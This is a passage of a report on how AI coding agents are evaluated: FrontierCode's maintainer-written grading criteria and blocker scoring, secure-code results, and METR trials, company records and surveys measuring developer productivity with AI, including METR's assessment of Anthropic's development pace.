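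Some of the flaws were easy to avoid. Wu and colleagues reran four models with one extra sentence asking for secure code. The share of tasks with working and secure code rose by 15 to 21 points for three of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 24.7% to 46.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. The extra sentence helped little with flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data a response may reveal.

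### How FrontierCode turns review into a score

Reviewing every new patch by hand would be too slow for a public leaderboard, so FrontierCode, a benchmark from June 2026, has maintainers write down their standards in advance. Its maker, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers built the first 150 tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each.

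The maintainer gives each task a list of criteria, and the grader checks them in several ways:

- Hidden tests check what the patch does, and commands check that the project still builds and meets its formatting rules.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. A test that passes there can't detect the fault.
- Limits on files and changed lines catch patches that alter more than they need to.
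- A language model reads the patch and judges matters such as design and readability.

On some tasks, a language model also adapts the hidden tests to the names and wording the agent chose. This could prevent failures like the one over the function name `get_annotation` in Pylint.

Some criteria are blockers, which means that the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. The others affect only the score. If xᵢ is 1 when a patch meets criterion i and 0 when it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, the score works out as

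score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker; otherwise Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ

A patch that misses only style criteria worth a tenth of the weight scores 90%, but missing a single blocker reduces the score to zero.

A blocker can concern code that produces the correct output. In one task, the agent has to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero, although a hidden test of the program's output would have accepted it.

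The task's author checks the criteria by trying to pass them with a deliberately incomplete solution, then writing a valid solution of a different kind to see whether they wrongly reject it. The author also writes four solutions of varying quality, which should receive clearly different scores. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does, but this figure comes from the benchmark's maker.

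### Version 2.0 and test-only scores

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has harder tasks from more projects than version 1.1, and its average reference solution changes 89% more lines. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which includes meeting requirements that the prompt doesn't state but that a careful programmer could work out. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

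The table gives the average scores in per cent, each at the model's best reasoning setting.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |
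| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |

The models are much further apart in version 2.0. The top two lost about 10 points each, while the others lost between 19 and 27.

Several of these models score much higher on benchmarks graded only by tests. Opus 5.5 led Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 64.8% in October. Kimi K3 wrote working code on about 90% of Wu and colleagues' tasks but scored 17.7% on FrontierCode 2.0.

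The ranking of models can also differ between benchmarks. In FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from Berkeley, agents rewrite the central code of 48 published computer science papers and try to outperform the original. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports 28 passes for Opus 5.5, 26 for Gemini 4 Argon and 22 for GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCode 2.0, Astra is 16.5 points ahead of Argon. Argon's four-task lead over Astra on FrontierCS 2 could be luck, but the results don't suggest that Argon is far behind Astra at writing code that works.

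These differences can't be attributed to code quality alone, because the tasks also differ. FrontierCode's prompts are short, while Wu and colleagues' instructions for the smallest tasks are about 250 lines long. FrontierCode's blockers also include ordinary tests of whether the code works, so a solution may score zero for reasons unrelated to its design.

A FrontierCode score isn't a pass rate either. If a share P of patches meet all the blockers, and those patches have an average score of m, the published score is

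S = P × m

Since m, the average score of patches without a blocking fault, can't exceed 1, the share of such patches is at least as high as the overall score. If Opus 5.5's patches without a blocking fault averaged 90%, they would make up about 51% of its patches, although its overall score is 45.5%.

The harness also affects these results. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the ranking combines models with different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Cognition's own Devin. Cognition therefore has a commercial interest in a ranking that it builds and runs itself. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models lead the ranking, which suggests that Cognition hasn't simply favoured its own products, but outsiders can't check the criteria. Cognition said at the launch that it had no plans to publish the tasks, because doing so could contaminate them.

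### What review adds and what it costs

FrontierCode's main advantage is that it can penalise a patch for poor design, needless changes or code that will be hard to maintain. Automatic measures of quality are cheaper but less informative. The data company Snorkel AI publishes results for SlopCodeBench, which measures how bloated and wordy a program becomes as agents work on it. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 fully solved nearly the same share of its stages (14.8% and 14.3%), but Opus 5.5's code was more verbose (0.35, against 0.23 for Astra). Opus 5.5 nevertheless leads FrontierCode. Extra lines are sometimes worth having, and a maintainer can tell when they are.

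That judgement takes so much time that it limits the number of tasks. At 40 hours each, the first 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

Maintainers also disagree. METR found that they accepted only 68% of human patches that had already been merged. Fixed criteria make the grading more repeatable, but another maintainer might have chosen different blockers. The thoroughness criteria are particularly hard to judge. OpenAI's audits treated tests for unstated requirements as faults because they reject correct code, whereas FrontierCode includes such requirements on purpose. Both positions make sense, because nobody could have deduced the `get_annotation` name from the issue, while a careful programmer might well look for a second copy of a bug. In less clear cases, the score depends on what one maintainer thinks an outsider should have noticed.

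The most serious limitation is that the agent can't revise its patch after review. A maintainer who disliked Opus 4.8's warning messages would normally leave a one-line comment, and the agent could probably fix them in a minute. FrontierCode instead scores the patch zero, the same as a patch that doesn't work at all.

Some evidence suggests that feedback helps. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, software attacked each patch and sent any successful attack back to the agent, for up to five rounds. Security improved in every configuration reported, and the code mostly kept working. But the software found and demonstrated the flaws automatically, and a human reviewer would have to spend time finding them. An agent that needs five rounds of comments may save a maintainer very little work. METR therefore suggests comparing how long agents and people take to produce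 a finished patch, including review and revisions.

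## Trials and records of real software work

The comparison METR suggests requires timing people on their own work, with and without AI. METR had run such a trial in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer chose tasks from their own to-do list, split the large ones into tasks of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

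METR randomised tasks rather than people, so a fast programmer's speed affected both groups alike. The developers had to describe each task before they learned whether they could use AI for it, so they couldn't save the easy ones for AI.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them about 20% of their time. At these rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developer would think it had taken about 48.

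The same models looked strong on benchmarks. Bhati puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code at 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified. That result is compatible with the trial's, because the benchmark counts tasks the model resolves alone, while the trial measured how long developers took. METR also ran an agent alone on a few of the trial's tasks. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review, so a developer who accepted such code would still have had work to do.

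### Why METR changed the design

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original group | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
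| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the real effect and thinks the developers probably gained more than estimated.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Suppose AI saves no time on four equally long tasks and 90% of the time on a fifth. The average saving is 18%, but if the developer keeps the fifth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

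METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and couldn't say how long a task had taken.

A fixed task avoids part of this problem because participants can't choose what to submit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant worked with AI, assigned at random to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) run faster. Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

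METR's newest estimate, 1.8, can't be compared directly with the 19% slowdown in the first trial. If x is the fractional change in the time a task takes, a person works 1/(1 + x) times as fast, which gives 0.84 for the first trial and 1.22 for the ten returning developers. Those figures compare work with AI to work without it, while the 1.8 compares two models, and the pilot that produced it had no group without AI to link the two scales. The pilot also used a single task whose goal could be measured with a clock, much like a benchmark task.

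### Trials with other developers and other tools

Earlier experiments had mostly found gains. In one by Peng and colleagues, which Bhati cites, programmers with GitHub Copilot wrote a small web server in 55.8% less time than those without it. They wrote it from scratch, whereas METR's developers worked in codebases built up over years. In a larger set of field experiments, some of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company were given Copilot. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the average gain was 26%, concentrated among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing.

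Those trials took place before agents became common, so their numbers are out of date, but the pattern may have lasted longer. Someone who knows a project well can write a fix quickly and loses time explaining the project to a model, while a newcomer would have had to look things up anyway. But METR's second trial doesn't clearly support this explanation. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature, and their measured gain was smaller than that of the returning developers. The confidence intervals are so wide that this difference could be due to chance.

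*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reviews other experiments, which had similarly mixed results. In one study, 19 people brought their own work, and AI resolved only about half of the tasks. Some experiments that gave AI to randomly chosen employees found no significant change in the number of pull requests merged, while one found a significant increase.

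The studies also measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counts 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes in the literature, and a single study typically uses five of them. The paper concludes that AI assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't allow a simple answer for every setting.

### Company records

Company records cover far more people than any trial, but researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, after the company offered them Claude Code and the command-line version of Copilot. They estimate that engineers who adopted either tool merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The increase lasted through the four months, so novelty alone doesn't explain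 it. It was also in addition to any gain from Copilot in the engineers' editors, which had been available to them for years.

Adopters weren't a random group. Engineers who had been opening two or more pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying the command-line Copilot than those who had opened none. Colleagues' use mattered more. An engineer's odds of trying the tool were 216% higher if over a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had recently used it than if none had, which would raise a 10% chance to about 26%. A team that is busy, well run and keen on new tools may merge more code for reasons largely unrelated to an agent. Employees of the company that sells Copilot also wrote the study.

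They warn that a merged pull request isn't the same as the value it delivers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, could follow the work further. They used records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, covering code, calendars and Jira, a system in which teams track jobs until they are done. Firms adopted AI at different times, which allowed a comparison called difference-in-differences:

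effect = (change at firms that adopted) − (change over the same period at firms that hadn't yet)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the firms, such as a slow December. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the timing depended partly on how long legal and security approval took.

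After firms adopted agents, their engineers produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits (saved changes) and 23% more pull requests, close to Microsoft's 24%. But the estimated increase in the number of Jira issues the firms finished was small and not statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. The issues hadn't become more time-consuming either, judging by a model that predicts how long an engineer would need for each. Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in employment that they could attribute to the agents.

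They trace the shortfall to code review. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and more of the changes needed revision. Slower reviews can offset much of the time saved on writing code. Suppose a team spends 40% of its time writing code, 20% reviewing it and 40% on everything else. If agents halve the writing time, the same work takes 80% as long, and the team can finish 25% more. If the extra code also makes reviewing take 50% longer, the work takes 90% as long, and the gain falls to 11%.

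The study counts a firm as having adopted agents even if few of its engineers use them, which lowers these averages. The data also end in March 2026, before the strongest current models came out. I'd still give this study more weight than the Microsoft one on how much more software gets finished, because the Microsoft study doesn't measure anything past pull requests.

### Agents' changes to public projects

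By February 2026, Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits on GitHub, according to METR. Anyone can study these commits, but researchers first have to identify them by looking for a line naming the agent in the commit message, for an agent's configuration files, or for telltale branch names. These signs can mislead, because developers can remove the line and a project can contain a configuration file for an agent that nobody uses. Murphy-Hill and colleagues list the results of such studies, which range from no effect to 40% more merged pull requests, with some large early gains that faded within months.

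More changes also make more work for the people who receive them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites Song and colleagues, who found that open-source projects using an AI assistant got more contributions but needed more coordination. It also cites Demirer and colleagues, who found more new applications on software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use.

One way to judge agents' changes is by the share that maintainers accept, but this rate depends heavily on which jobs people give the agents. In an invented example, maintainers accept 80% of agents' easy changes and 40% of their hard ones, compared with 90% and 60% for human changes. If 90% of the agents' changes are easy but only 30% of the human ones are, the agents' overall rate is 76% and the humans' is 69%, even though the agents do worse on both kinds of job. People may also discard an agent's failed attempts or repair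 its code before submitting it, so the acceptance rate measures the person and the agent together.

Review time has the same problem, since small, easy changes go through quickly whoever wrote them. A quick approval could also mean that the reviewer hardly looked. Reverts, where a project undoes a change it had accepted, are closer to what a user cares about, but a study that ends soon after the changes went in will miss many of them. Maintainers also often fix a bad change instead of reverting it.

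### What developers report

Surveys are the easiest evidence to collect and usually the most favorable to AI. In spring 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, a quarter of them software engineers, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast. METR also asked, in three different ways, how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

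METR expected the speed figure to be higher. For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand. Without AI, though, the researcher wouldn't have built it, because it wasn't worth a week of work.

Even the value figures may be too high. Respondents recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were slower with AI but believed they were faster. The two groups were different people with different jobs, so the recollection could be accurate, but the trial is a good reason to doubt it. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial's result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the published work of two of them, and was confident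 that both had overstated their gains.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. In a separate experiment, METR (2026) tried to avoid relying on opinions. It had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimates came to between 1.5 and 13 times the time the staff had spent. Like the survey, this method relies on guesses about work that nobody did by hand, though the model makes them instead of the respondents. It also covers only the tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code.

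### Inside Anthropic

AI companies have better records of their software work than outsiders do, and they use newer models. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers if each line of code is as good as before and the code is no more verbose. That condition is doubtful, because maintainers reject some agents' patches for being verbose. Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

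Anthropic has also surveyed its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and thought the survey it included gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. The surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents.

METR's November 2026 assessment, which found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace, drew on much more evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, holding some fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

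In the main measurement, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

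The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old rate. Including the unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If the pace has doubled and the effects of the different causes simply add up, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up in the coming year.

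This assessment is limited as a check on benchmarks because the index is itself made from benchmark scores. METR restricts its conclusion to well-specified tasks. The evidence that Anthropic redacted might not settle whether other work has sped up as much, since METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

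METR also used its access to check Anthropic's judgement that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Why scores and results at work differ

Real software work requires people to find out what the customer wants, connect private systems and persuade a reviewer, and benchmarks leave these tasks out. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites SaaSBench, a test in which agents still have trouble configuring business systems with many parts. Judgement is also a weak point, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests.

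All of that makes benchmark scores look too high, but working with people can also make an agent more useful than its score indicates. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a physicist who supervised an agent writing scientific software. The agent's code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist saw that one calculation made no physical sense. The code would have passed a benchmark's tests with the error in it. On the other hand, a benchmark gives no credit when an agent gets most of a job right and a person finishes it in five minutes.

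Whether an unreliable agent saves time depends on how much attention it needs. Suppose that a job takes a person T minutes by hand. Explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes a minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person starts again after every failure, the expected time with the agent is

a + (1 − p)T

This is less than T whenever p is greater than a/T. On a two-hour job that needs ten minutes of explaining and checking, an agent that succeeds one time in ten is worth trying. On a half-hour job that needs 20 minutes, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time raises the expected time to 32 minutes. The developers in METR's first trial had jobs of an hour or two and knew the code so well that T was low for them, while a stayed high because the patches were poor. The formula assumes that the person notices every failure. A missed failure causes problems later,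 possibly for someone else.

A better model raises p and often lowers a, so benchmark gains should carry over to real work to some extent. The natural way to check is to correlate models' benchmark scores with their results at work. Field studies are poorly suited to this because they track products, such as Claude Code or Copilot, that can each run several models. In Hong's test on real work, all six models fell short of the standard, so a pass-or-fail result can't show which models did better.

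METR named the two models in its November pilot, and both have published scores. Fable 5 scores 27 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, and people in the pilot reached the same result in 45% less time with it. The models rank in the same order on both measures, but a correlation calculated from two models would be meaningless, because any two points lie on a straight line. Nobody could have predicted from the benchmark lead that the speed-up would be 1.8 times rather than 1.2 or 3.
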